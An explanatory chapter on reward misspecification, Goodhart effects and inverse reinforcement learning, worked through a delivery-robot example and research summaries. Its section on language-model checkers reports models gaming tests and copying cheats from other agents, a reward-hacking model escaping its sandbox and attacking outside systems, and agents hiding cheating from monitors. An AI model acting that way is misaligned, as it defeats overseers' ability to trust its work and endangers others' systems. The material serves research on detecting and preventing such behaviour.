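Both rewards rank the three routes in the same order. But suppose the robot tosses a coin to choose between the path and the wandering route. Its expected return is ½ × 2 + ½ × (−6) = −2 under either reward. The owner would prefer the coin toss to the flower bed (−2 against −4), but the written reward ranks the flower bed higher (0 against −2), so the pair of rewards is hackable.

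The general argument uses the same trick. Suppose two rewards never disagree in this way, and each ranks some policies above others. Then one policy is best under both rewards and another is worst under both. If an agent follows the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise, its expected return under each reward rises steadily from the minimum to the maximum as λ goes from 0 to 1. So for any other policy π, some value α of λ matches π's return under the first reward, and some value β matches it under the second. If α and β were different, a mixture with λ halfway between them would beat π under one reward and lose to it under the other, contradicting the assumption. So α and β are equal for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies identically.

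In this version of the proof, the agent can toss a coin once and remember the result. Skalse and colleagues prove the same for policies without memory, which choose each action with fixed probabilities that depend only on the state. Over all such policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. The result also holds if we consider only policies that score well on the proxy, or only those that rarely act at random. But for a finite list of policies, some useful unhackable proxy always exists.

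The theorem is only about what could happen. In yard one, the reward with c = 3 is hackable, yet a robot that maximises it takes the path and has zero regret. The definition does not depend on how large a loss is. It also counts policies with a low proxy return and a high true return, which an optimiser is unlikely to find. For example, Skalse and colleagues remark that an agent learning to wash dishes will probably not solve climate change in the process. They call their definition "arguably too strict" and recommend validating a policy trained on a learned reward before using it.

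### Why optimisation first helps and then harms

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Exam results track what students know until they have a strong enough incentive to cheat. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains why the same can happen to a proxy reward.

For each state and action, we can count how often a policy takes that action in that state, discounting later occasions. The policy's expected return is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action. A policy's counts are the coordinates of a point in a space with many dimensions, and the points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces. Training on a reward moves the policy's point through this solid in roughly the direction that raises the reward fastest. When the point reaches a face,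 it can't go further in that direction, so it slides along the face in whichever direction still raises the reward.

As a simplified two-dimensional example, suppose a cleaning robot has six minutes. Cleaning a room takes two minutes, and hiding a room's dirt under a rug takes one. Let x be the number of rooms cleaned and y the number with hidden dirt, so 2x + y ≤ 6. The owner cares only about x, but the sensor can't distinguish a clean room from one with hidden dirt, so the proxy reward is x + y.

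The robot starts by doing nothing, so the proxy and the owner's return are both 0. The proxy rises fastest if x and y increase together, so training moves the robot to x = 2 and y = 2, which uses all of its time. The proxy is now 4 and the owner's return is 2. The robot can then raise the proxy only by giving up each cleaned room for two hidden ones, and training ends at x = 0 and y = 6, where the proxy is 6 and the owner's return is back to 0.

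How soon to stop depends on the angle between the two rewards. Here the proxy reward for the two kinds of room is (1, 1) and the owner's is (1, 0), so the angle θ is 45 degrees. At any angle below 90 degrees, the first stretch through the interior of the solid increases the owner's reward. Karwowski and colleagues show that it's safe to continue as long as the proxy reward rises, per unit of distance, by at least sin θ times the length of the proxy's reward vector. Here that threshold is 0.71 × 1.41 = 1. On the first stretch the proxy reward rises by 4 over a distance of 2.8, about 1.4 per unit. On the second it rises by 2 over a distance of 4.5, about 0.45 per unit, so the rule stops the robot at x = 2.

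They tested this in small simulated worlds such as grids and trees. In each they drew a true reward at random and built ten proxies at increasing distances from it. In 19.3% of 30,400 results, the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation increased. Stopping early prevented the fall every time, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the world. The rule stops as soon as any reward within the angle θ would begin to fall, even if the true reward would have kept rising. It also needs an upper limit on θ, which in practice the designer has to estimate, for instance from expert judgments of a few policies. If that limit is too low, the guarantee no longer holds.

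The 19.3% comes from random rewards, and people's mistakes aren't random. Optimising a bad proxy also doesn't always help at first. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, trained a robot on a sensor that couldn't distinguish clean floor from covered dirt. The robot reached a sensor score of 23 out of 24 but never put any dirt in the bin, and the true reward stayed near zero throughout training. When Osei penalised covering dirt and failing to deliver it, and added some demonstrations of proper cleaning, the robot reached the same sensor score and delivered two of the four pieces of dirt. The fix worked on a single layout, and Osei had to know which behaviours to penalise.

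### Tests and checkers for language models

Developers now use reinforcement learning to teach language models much of their mathematics and coding. The written reward is often an automatic checker, which compares an answer with a known solution or runs the model's code against tests. The checker gives 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one. Where no simple test exists, developers can write a rubric, a list of criteria that another model uses to grade the answer.

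*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) works out when training on a checker's mistakes does damage. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) Let p be the share of answers that the checker accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the checker never rejects a right answer, the share of right answers is p(1 − q). Suppose training raises p from 0.5 to 0.9 and q from 0.3 to 0.7. The average reward nearly doubles, but the share of right answers falls from 0.35 to 0.27. The same arithmetic applies to a rubric with a pass mark, if right answers always pass.

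The problem can get worse with training because the model learns from its own accepted answers. The more of them are wrong, the more the next update favours wrong answers. In a small simulation, a policy that started at q = 0.1 improved on both measures. One that started at 0.3 gave more right answers for a while and then fewer, and one that started at 0.5 got steadily worse.

Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model to replace digits in a sequence, using a checker that looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that was wrong except for those two digits. After 20 rounds of training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test questions, but only 2.2% were right. The researchers designed the task to be easy to exploit, so the result doesn't show how large the gap between accepted and correct answers usually is.

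Analyzing the training record alone could not have revealed this. The checker gives the same verdicts whether or not the answers it accepts are right, so training produces the same record either way, and more data from the same checker doesn't help. Monitoring can still work if a person or another model that understands the task reads the answers and judges them, because this adds information from outside the checker. When the researchers picked a random quarter of the accepted answers, revealed which were right, and used this to correct the training, the model got 95.2% of its test answers right.

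A model that learns to cheat on tests may go on to do worse things. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model at Anthropic on 80 of the company's real training environments that they knew to be hackable. They meant this to plausibly represent a training run in which nobody had worked to prevent reward hacking. The model learned to hack its rewards. Then, in simulated security tests, it broke out of its restricted environment and attacked other organisations' systems to get the correct answers. It also interfered with the reward it was given. The version from before this training never made an unauthorised attack.

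In tests without a clear grader, the same model appeared well behaved. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or sought reward beyond the task. Their summary gives no rates, and they chose the environments because they were flawed. They conclude only tentatively that reward hacking contributed to recent real security incidents. In its assessment of such incidents, Anthropic admits that its checks before release did not reveal misalignment that severe. It expects reward hacking to become harder to reduce as models advance.

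### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also pick up cheating from one another without any training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), language-model agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the test. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. Across 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, Vaid varied what the agents could see of each other's work.

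In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. The difference came from a sentence in the team instructions, which said that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When single agents got that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, while 4 of 68 cheated after Vaid removed it from the team instructions. The agents had been told plainly what people wanted, but a description of what the checker would accept was enough to make many of them cheat.

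Seeing a teammate's accepted cheat had a larger effect. Of the agents who saw one, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. Agents probably copy cheats because an "accepted" label works as permission, and because the record contains a working method for passing a test that honest code can't pass.

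The size of the effect depended on the model. When shown an accepted cheat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never cheated, while OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated in 96% of cases and its gpt-5.6-terra in 58%.

Vaid then put one cheating agent in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. After three rounds, 12% of agents were cheating when honest agents gave warnings, and 30% when they didn't. In smaller teams, though, once a cheat was marked as accepted in the record, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

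It is less clear whether the habit lasts. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When fresh agents took over with only written notes, 39% cheated, and when the networks moved on to a second problem, no agents cheated. Every task had a faulty test, and the experimenter planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results don't show how often such outbreaks start in ordinary use.

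### Signs of a faulty reward

The clearest warning that a written reward is going wrong is a proxy that keeps rising while a separately logged measure gets worse. That measure has to stay out of the reward and carry information the reward lacks. It could be travel time for the merging cars, or the number of flower-bed squares crossed for the delivery robot. For a language model, people can review a random sample of the answers the checker accepted.

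Very high scores also deserve a closer look, because the stopped car on the ramp and BIRD's unnatural robot policies both earned them. People can't watch every run when there are thousands. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to read each agent's full sequence of reasoning and actions and flag any that break the rules or go outside the task. The monitor misses some cases, so the institute treats its counts as lower bounds. Developers should be careful about adding such a monitor to the reward. Vaid cites an earlier experiment in which agents trained that way kept cheating and wrote reasoning that hid it.

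An abrupt change in behaviour during training, or from one model size to the next, is another reason to stop and check. Pan and colleagues tried to automate this check using a trusted policy that people had already found acceptable. As a new policy runs, a detector calculates how differently the trusted policy would have acted in the same situations. On one traffic task, two of the detectors gave a bad policy a higher alarm score than an acceptable one 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But every detector they list scored below 60% on at least one of the five tasks. Distance from a trusted policy is also an ambiguous signal, since an agent that has found a better way to do the job will act differently too.

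## Inferring a reward from demonstrations

An owner who sets c by trial and error in yard one can stop at 3 and never notice the mistake. Inverse reinforcement learning instead estimates c from the owner's walks. An engineer collects demonstrations, decides what the reward can depend on, and chooses a human model, which is an assumption about how a person's goals shape their actions. The engineer then fits the reward to the demonstrations, trains a policy on it, and compares the policy's behavior with the person's.

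### Demonstrations, features and human models

People can record demonstrations specifically to infer a reward from them. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004), two minutes of driving in a simulator were enough to convey a driving style. Such recordings take little effort to make and contain little noise, but people may not demonstrate what they want. *Imitation Learning*, a chapter of Stanford University lecture notes, mentions an experiment in which people demonstrated good driving in a simulator and later thought they had been too aggressive.

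Records of everyday behavior are plentiful but messy. For *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) used over 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too noisy or too full of loops.

Most of the classic algorithms assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties of a state or action:

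R(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + … = w · φ(s, a)

The delivery robot's features would be deliveries, steps and flower-bed squares, with weights of 10, −1 and −c. Learning the weights for a short list of features takes few demonstrations, and the weights are easy to read. But somebody still has to write the list and could leave something out, just as with a written reward. A neural network can find combinations of features that nobody thought of, though it usually needs more data and is harder to inspect.

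The simplest model of the human assumes that the person always acts optimally. This makes the mathematics easy, but a single lapse contradicts the model. Boltzmann rationality allows for lapses by assuming that the person is exponentially more likely to choose better actions. Its parameter β sets how reliably the person chooses well. The person chooses at random when β = 0 and almost always picks the best option when β is large.

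### Rewards that make the person optimal

The earliest of these algorithms in machine learning, from *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumes an optimal person and a completely known policy π. Suppose the reward depends only on the state. The policy is then optimal if, in every state s, the person's action leads to states at least as valuable as any other action a would. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives this condition from the equation for the best achievable value:

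Σ T(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here V is the value of each state under the person's policy. V is a linear function of the rewards, so these are linear inequalities, and a standard linear programme can search for rewards that satisfy them. Many do, including a reward of zero everywhere. Ng and Russell therefore added a way to choose. Their programme maximises

Σ over s of [ Q(s, π(s)) − max over a ≠ π(s) of Q(s, a) ] − λ Σ over s of |R(s)|

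where Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and following the person's policy afterwards. The first sum favours rewards under which every departure from the person's policy is costly. The second favours small, simple rewards, and a cap on the size of each reward keeps the answer finite.

Suppose the owner always takes the path in yard one, and only c is unknown. The path is worth 2 and the bed 6 − 2c, so the owner's choice is optimal whenever c is at least 2. Counting only the choice between the two routes, the programme maximises (2c − 4) − 2λc. If c is capped at 20, the programme returns c = 20 when λ is below 1 and c = 2 when λ is above 1. The walks only rule out values of c below 2, so the value returned depends on λ and the cap, which the engineer chose.

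An occasional lapse causes a different problem. If the owner crosses the bed one time in ten, both routes can be optimal only if they have equal returns, so c must be exactly 2. The robot would conclude that the owner doesn't mind which route it takes.

The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that Ng and Russell's algorithm for recorded trajectories replaces the table of rewards with a weighted sum of features.

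### Matching the person's features

Abbeel and Ng found a way to perform as well as the person without identifying the reward. For any policy π, they add up how much of each feature it collects on average, with later amounts discounted:

μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ]

A policy's feature expectations, μ(π), are the total amounts of each feature it is expected to accumulate. If the reward is a sum of features weighted by w, the policy's expected return is w · μ(π). Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same expected return, whatever the weights are. If their feature expectations are at most ε apart, their expected returns differ by at most ε, as long as the true weight vector has length at most 1.

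The algorithm builds up a list of policies:

1. Start with any policy and calculate its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the person beats every policy on the list by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, train the best policy for those weights, add it to the list and go back to step 2.

When the algorithm stops, at least one policy on the list comes within ε of the person's return under the true weights. The designer can test the policies and pick one, or have the agent choose among them at random, with probabilities set so that its average totals match the person's.

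Abbeel and Ng proved that the algorithm always stops, and calculated how many demonstrations are enough. With k features and a failure probability of δ, that number is

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

For 15 features, a 5% chance of failure and a loss of at most a tenth of the largest possible return, the bound is about 19,000 demonstrations. This is very cautious. In the driving simulator, which also had 15 features, a single two-minute recording of each style was enough to learn a policy that looked like the demonstration. In one of the five styles, which was to hit as many cars as possible, the demonstrator was in collision about 12% of the time and the learned policy about 13%.

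The weights behind these policies are less reliable. In another driving style, the demonstrator stayed in the middle lane and ignored all other cars, but the learned reward gave a small positive weight to collisions. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee covers the policy's performance but not the weights.

It also guarantees only a return about as high as the person's. An owner who takes the path nine times in ten averages 7.6 steps and 0.2 flower-bed squares. A robot that crosses the bed one time in ten matches these averages, so its return equals the owner's for any c. At c = 5, that return is 10 − 7.6 − 1 = 1.4, while a robot that always took the path would get 2.

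If the person is imperfect, there may also be no weights that make the person beat every other policy, and step 2 then returns weights of zero. Maximum margin planning, a method from 2006, handles this by letting the person fall short of the required margin, with a penalty for the shortfall. Stanford University's notes describe a second improvement, requiring a wider margin over policies less like the person's. But the method still doesn't model how people make mistakes.

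### Fitting c in yard one

Under Boltzmann rationality, the owner's lapses carry information. Suppose the probability of each route is proportional to exp(β × return). In yard one, the odds of the path against the bed then satisfy

ln[ P(path) / P(bed) ] = β[2 − (6 − 2c)] = β(2c − 4)

The owner takes the path 9 times in 10, so the odds are 9 to 1 and the left-hand side is ln 9 = 2.197. We need β to solve for c. Suppose we also watched the owner choose between two paths without flowers, one 3 steps longer than the other, and the owner took the shorter one three times in four. Then ln 3 = 3β, so β = 0.366. Substituting this into the equation for yard one gives 2c − 4 = 2.197 / 0.366 = 6, so c = 5.

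This works because we fixed the penalty for a step at 1. If every reward were free to vary, doubling them all and halving β would predict the same choices, so c = 5 would mean nothing on its own. Both routes end at the door, so the reward of 10 for the delivery cancels out and we can't infer it from these walks. We can't infer β from them either, because any β and c with β(2c − 4) = 2.197 fit them equally well. An error in β therefore leads to an error in c.

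### Bayesian and maximum-entropy methods

Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, applies this human model to every action. It starts with a prior, which says how plausible each reward is before any observations, and multiplies it by the probability of the demonstrations under that reward:

P(R | demonstrations) ∝ P(R) × Π P(a | s, R), where P(a | s, R) ∝ exp(βQ*(s, a))

Q*(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The result is a probability for every candidate reward, whereas the linear programme returns a single answer. Suppose c can only be 3, 5 or 8, each equally plausible at first, and β is 0.366. After ten walks, nine of them by the path, the probabilities are 16% for 3, 66% for 5 and 18% for 8. After 100 walks in the same proportion, c = 5 is almost certain. An engineer can use these probabilities to decide when to collect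 more data. The drawback is the amount of computation, because finding Q* for each candidate reward means solving a separate planning problem.

Ziebart and colleagues objected to models in which the demonstrator chooses one action at a time. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B. One branches off at the start, and the other two share a stretch of road before they separate. A driver who chooses at random at each fork takes the early branch half the time and each of the other routes a quarter of the time. Under such a model, the best route may not even be the most likely one.

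They applied the exponential rule to whole routes. If f is the vector of feature totals along a route ζ, then

P(ζ) = exp(θ · f) / Z(θ)

where Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ · f) over all possible routes. The weights θ combine β and w, so a separate β is unnecessary. Ziebart and colleagues chose this formula to settle an ambiguity in Abbeel and Ng's method. Many different mixtures of routes can match a person's feature totals, and some of them favour particular routes for no reason. Of all the distributions that match, this one has the greatest entropy, meaning that it adds no preferences beyond those needed for the match.

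Fitting θ means making the demonstrated routes as probable as possible. The slope of the log-probability has a simple form:

average demonstrated feature totals − feature totals expected under θ

If the model predicts more flower-bed squares than the owner crossed, the penalty for them is too low, and the algorithm raises it. In yard one, the owner crosses an average of 0.2 flower-bed squares per walk. With β at 0.366, the fit goes as follows.

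| Guess for c | Predicted share of walks on the bed | Expected squares | Demonstrated − expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 1.00 | −0.80 |
| 3 | 32% | 0.65 | −0.45 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.20 | 0 |
| 8 | 1% | 0.02 | +0.18 |

A real road network has too many routes to list, so the algorithm works backwards from the destination, much as value iteration does, to find the probability of each turn. It then works forwards from the start to calculate the expected number of visits to each road segment. When transitions are deterministic, the log-probability has a single peak, so gradient ascent can't get stuck at a wrong answer. When transitions are random, the method relies on an approximation.

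The Pittsburgh road network had over 300,000 segments, which Ziebart and colleagues described with 22 features such as road type and the number of left turns. They trained on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the rest. The predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the taxi's actual route, compared with 77.7% for the best version of the action-by-action model, 75.3% for maximum margin planning and 72.4% for the fastest route, which ignores preferences.

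Whole-route models count every variant of a route separately. Suppose the owner could cross the bed in yard one in three equally good ways. The odds of 9 to 1 now compare the path with all three crossings together, so β(2c − 4) = ln 27 and the fit gives c = 6.5. The action-by-action model still gives c = 5 if the owner first chooses between path and bed and then picks a crossing. The owner's choices are the same in both cases, so the fitted penalty depends partly on how the engineer describes the options.

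### Adversarial methods

Most of these algorithms have to solve a planning or reinforcement learning problem at every update, which is slow when there are many states. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, instead alternates between training a policy and training a discriminator. The discriminator D estimates the probability that a piece of behaviour came from the person rather than the agent. The agent's reward is −ln(1 − D), which is higher for behaviour that resembles the person's.

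As Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, explain, the best possible discriminator is

D = (person's frequency) / (person's frequency + agent's frequency)

Suppose the owner crosses the bed on 10% of walks and the robot on 40%. Then D is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 for the bed and 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.6 for the path. The rewards are 0.22 and 0.92, which push the robot towards the path. Once the robot crosses on 10% of walks too, D is 0.5 for both routes, so the rewards are equal. The robot now imitates the owner, but the final reward contains no information about flowers and would be useless in another yard.

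Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Fu, Luo and Levine introduced in 2018, keeps the reward by building the agent's own policy into the discriminator:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s))

When the robot matches the owner, D is again 0.5, which now requires exp(f) to equal the probability of the chosen action. If we treat each route as a single action, f(path) − f(bed) = ln 0.9 − ln 0.1 = 2.197. This is the same difference as before, so β = 0.366 again gives c = 5.

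Over several steps, f could also absorb bonuses for progress that make no difference to the best policy in the original yard. AIRL therefore splits it into two parts:

f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The terms in h have the same form as the bonuses in Ng, Harada and Russell's shaping theorem, so h can absorb the shaping and leave the reward in g. Fu, Luo and Levine proved that g recovers the true reward up to a constant under conditions that include deterministic transitions and a reward that depends only on the state. The constant still matters in tasks that vary in length.

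Feature matching and GAIL are suitable when the agent will work in the setting where the person gave the demonstrations. An engineer who needs a reward to use in other settings should choose a Bayesian method, a maximum-entropy method or AIRL.

### Comparing the result with the person

A robot that plans with c = 5 takes the path in yard one every time, while the owner takes it 9 times in 10. This difference doesn't mean that the fit is wrong, because the human model treats the tenth walk as a lapse, which the robot has no reason to copy. It is better to compare the model's predictions with the person's choices, preferably in situations that the fit didn't use. With c = 5 and β = 0.366, the model predicts that the owner will take the path on 68% of walks in yard two and 32% in yard three. If the owner took it on 90% of walks in yard three, something would be wrong with the reward or the human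 model.

### Routes in Google Maps

Google has applied these methods to route planning on a much larger scale. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a road network with 200 million states. The demonstrations are trips people took using the app's navigation, with identifying details removed. The reward depends on predicted travel time, distance, speed limit, road surface and other properties of each road.

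The researchers had a practical reason to learn a reward instead of a policy. Every destination creates a slightly different decision process, so a policy has to represent what to do on each road for each destination. A road's reward stays the same wherever the driver is going, so Google can calculate all the rewards once, store them, and answer each request with a fast search for the best route.

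Maximum-entropy IRL needed a lot of computation at this size, while maximum margin planning needed little but handled noisy behaviour poorly. The new algorithm, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP), combines them. For the first H steps away from a demonstrated route, it considers all continuations, as maximum-entropy IRL does. Beyond that, it assumes the driver takes the single best route. RHIP essentially reduces to maximum margin planning when H = 0, Bayesian IRL's action model when H = 1, and maximum-entropy IRL when H is unlimited. *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) reports that, with a well-chosen H, RHIP trained 70% faster than maximum-entropy IRL and produced slightly more accurate routes.

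The table gives the percentage of car trips in a set of metropolitan areas that exactly matched the recommended route. The fastest route matched 40.3% of trips, and the fastest route with hand-designed penalties matched 42.7%.

| Method | Weighted features | Neural network | Weights for individual roads | Network and road weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 42.4 | 42.4 | 48.5 | 46.8 |
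| Bayesian | 45.2 | 46.2 | 49.0 | 49.9 |
| Maximum entropy | 45.2 | 45.4 | 49.2 | 50.1 |
| RHIP | 45.5 | 46.3 | 49.3 | 50.3 |

What the reward could depend on mattered more than which of the last three methods was used. Moving from a few weighted features to the richest reward added about 5 percentage points, while the three methods were within half a point of each other when they used the richest reward. A neural network on its own added little.

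Worldwide, RHIP raised the match rate for cars from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative improvement of 15.9%. For two-wheelers such as scooters, the relative improvement was 24.1%. Many of the drivers were presumably following the app's existing suggestions when Google recorded their trips. That should favour the old system, so it probably doesn't explain the gain.

Some of the improvement came from correcting the written reward. In Nottingham, Google Maps had marked a road as private because of a large gate and was sending drivers on a long detour. The gate was almost never closed, and drivers regularly used the road. IRL gave the road a large positive reward, and the app began to recommend it. Barnes suggests finding other such errors by looking for roads where the learned and written rewards differ most.

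### Demonstrations in language models

Developers of language models already use demonstrations in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on prompts paired with good responses. In decision-process terms, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. Fine-tuning adjusts the model to make each token of the demonstrated response as probable as possible. This is behavioural cloning, as Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*.

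Transitions are unusually simple for a language model, since choosing a token just adds it to the text, but a cloned model can still drift away from the demonstrations. Zeng and colleagues describe an IRL method that trains on the language model's own responses as well as the demonstrations. It first trains a reward model to score each demonstration above the language model's response to the same prompt. It then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce higher-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. It repeats both steps with new responses.

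They tested this on a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions with answers graded out of 10, its score rose from 5.37 to 6.33 after one round and 6.60 after two. A rival method called SPIN, which also compares demonstrations with the model's own responses but has no separate reward model, reached 6.16 and then fell to 3.29. Another language model wrote the demonstrations, so the experiment shows that IRL can extract more from a set of responses, but it is only indirect evidence that IRL captures what people want.

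### PARED

Wiliński and colleagues wanted a reward that people could inspect. Their method, PARED, published in July 2026, reduces each response to eight numbers:

- a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score, both from another language model
- the shares of the text that belong to each of five topics, which an algorithm finds automatically
- the length of the response

A discriminator then estimates the probability D that a response with these numbers is a demonstration rather than the model's output. It is a logistic regression on the eight numbers, their squares and their pairwise products, so it has only 44 weights and a constant. The reward is ln D. Like GAIL, PARED alternates between training the model and refitting the discriminator to the model's recent responses.

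The main experiment used 4,000 demonstrations, half for adults and half for children. Despite the paper's title, GPT-5.1 wrote them, following instructions for each audience. The researchers trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and repeated the experiment with a small Gemma model. Another language model compared the trained model's responses with the original model's. It judged every pair twice, once in each order, and the researchers left out pairs where its two judgments differed. The table shows how often the trained model won.

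| Training | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning alone | 79.0% | 50.1% |
| PARED alone | 72.1% | 51.7% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 82.0% | 54.2% |
| Fine-tuning, then the two scores as reward | 73.8% | 75.9% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% | 61.8% |

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model to prefer the demonstrations to saved responses, without a separate reward. The fourth row is for reinforcement learning on the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores.

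PARED added 6.8 points to fine-tuning on Qwen, but without fine-tuning it did worse than fine-tuning alone. On Qwen it also beat training directly on the two scores, which suggests that the demonstrations contained information about how to balance them. On Gemma, training directly on the scores did much better than PARED. PARED's gain on Gemma was mostly in responses for children, and responses for adults did not improve over fine-tuning.

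Closer imitation may not explain the gain on Qwen. After fine-tuning, the model's eight numbers were already distributed much like those of the demonstrations, and PARED moved them further away while the win rate rose. The researchers acknowledge that some of the improvement may reflect the judge's preferences in style or length.

They also tested whether a model could exploit the learned reward. The initial discriminator gave longer responses a higher score, so they froze it and trained the fine-tuned Qwen model against it. The average response grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, while the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, a randomly chosen demonstration scored higher than a randomly chosen model response only about 8% of the time, but the model's win rate was only 58.1%.

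When the researchers refitted the discriminator during training, the average length rose only from 553 to 648 tokens, and the win rate was 85.8%. Removing length from the features also worked, giving a win rate of 83.7% with a frozen discriminator and 84.6% with refitting. This suggests that most of the benefit of refitting came from closing the length loophole.

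## Why demonstrations leave the reward undetermined

We could infer c = 5 from the owner's walks in yard one only because we knew how reliably the owner chooses and the penalty for each step. Without those two facts, many other rewards would have fitted the walks equally well. Even if the human model is exactly right and we can watch the owner forever, more than one reward fits the demonstrations.

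In the extreme case, the reward is zero everywhere, so every policy, including the owner's, has a return of zero and is optimal. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) points out that any constant reward has the same effect in tasks that never end. Researchers call a reward identifiable if unlimited data could single it out.

### Bounds on c from three yards

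Suppose the owner is perfectly rational, a step costs 1, and only c is unknown. If the path takes n steps, it returns 10 − n, while crossing the bed returns 6 − 2c. The owner therefore takes the path if c is above (n − 4)/2 and crosses the bed if c is below it.

| Yard | Steps by the path | Owner's choice | What the choice shows | Range for c so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 8 | path | c is above 2 | above 2 |
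| Two | 12 | path | c is above 4 | above 4 |
| Three | 16 | bed | c is below 6 | 4 to 6 |

We would learn no more from a thousand walks through yard one than from the first, because a rational owner makes the same choice every time. We can learn more from an owner who sometimes makes mistakes, because how often the mistakes happen depends on how much worse the bed is, but only if we model the mistakes correctly.

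Knowing that c is between 4 and 6 is enough for some decisions. In a yard where the path takes 10 steps, the bed is better only if c is below 3, so every reward in the range recommends the path. If the path takes 14 steps, the bed is better if c is below 5, so the robot may choose wrongly, but it would lose at most 2 units of reward.

If the penalty for a step were unknown too, we could infer from the three yards only that a flower-bed square is between 4 and 6 times as bad as a step. We still can't infer anything about the reward for a delivery from them, but this does no harm until the robot can refuse a job. A robot that had inferred a delivery reward of 0 would then never leave home, even though the owner values a delivery in yard one at 2.

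### Changes that leave behaviour the same

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out which changes to a reward cannot be detected from any amount of data. They let the reward depend on the current state, the action and the next state.

| Change | Why behaviour stays the same | When it can cause errors |
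|---|---|---|
| Scaling: multiplying every reward by the same positive number | The ranking of policies doesn't change | The engineer adds another reward, such as a battery cost |
| Potential shaping | The bonuses cancel along every route | Actions have new effects, or the discount factor changes |
| Redistribution over next states | Each action's expected reward stays the same | The probabilities of the next states change |

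How much of the reward remains undetermined depends on the model of the human. A perfectly rational person's behaviour fits every reward under which the same actions are best. The behaviour of a Boltzmann-rational person with a known β reveals more, including the reward's scale, because doubling the rewards would make lapses rarer. The only changes to the reward that don't affect this person's behaviour are shaping, redistribution, and changes in places the person could never reach. Skalse and colleagues show that none of this ambiguity matters if the robot only needs an optimal policy for the environment where the demonstrations took place.

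Cao and colleagues give a formula for all the rewards that fit a policy. They use rewards that depend only on the state and action, and a person who gets a small bonus for acting unpredictably, which leads to a choice rule much like Boltzmann rationality. Pick any number v(s) for each state. Exactly one reward then produces the person's policy π and makes v(s) the value of each state:

R(s, a) = (1/β) ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

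With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 100 rewards to find. The policy supplies 4 independent probabilities in each state, or 80 in all, which leaves 20 numbers free, one for each state.

These numbers can take any value because a choice shows how good an action is overall, but not how much of that comes from its immediate reward and how much from what it leads to later. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) give a simple example in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*. An agent that moves from A to B may like B or dislike A.

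### When the environment changes

Suppose that on wet grass beside the flower bed, a step moves forward with probability 0.9 and slips into the bed with probability 0.1. The true reward is −1 for moving forward and −6 for slipping, which averages −1.5. A false reward of −2 for moving forward and +3 for slipping has the same average, so nobody can tell the two apart from demonstrations on this lawn. If heavy rain then raises the chance of slipping to 0.5, the true average falls to −3.5. The false average rises to +0.5, so a robot with the false reward would do best to stay on the slippery grass forever.

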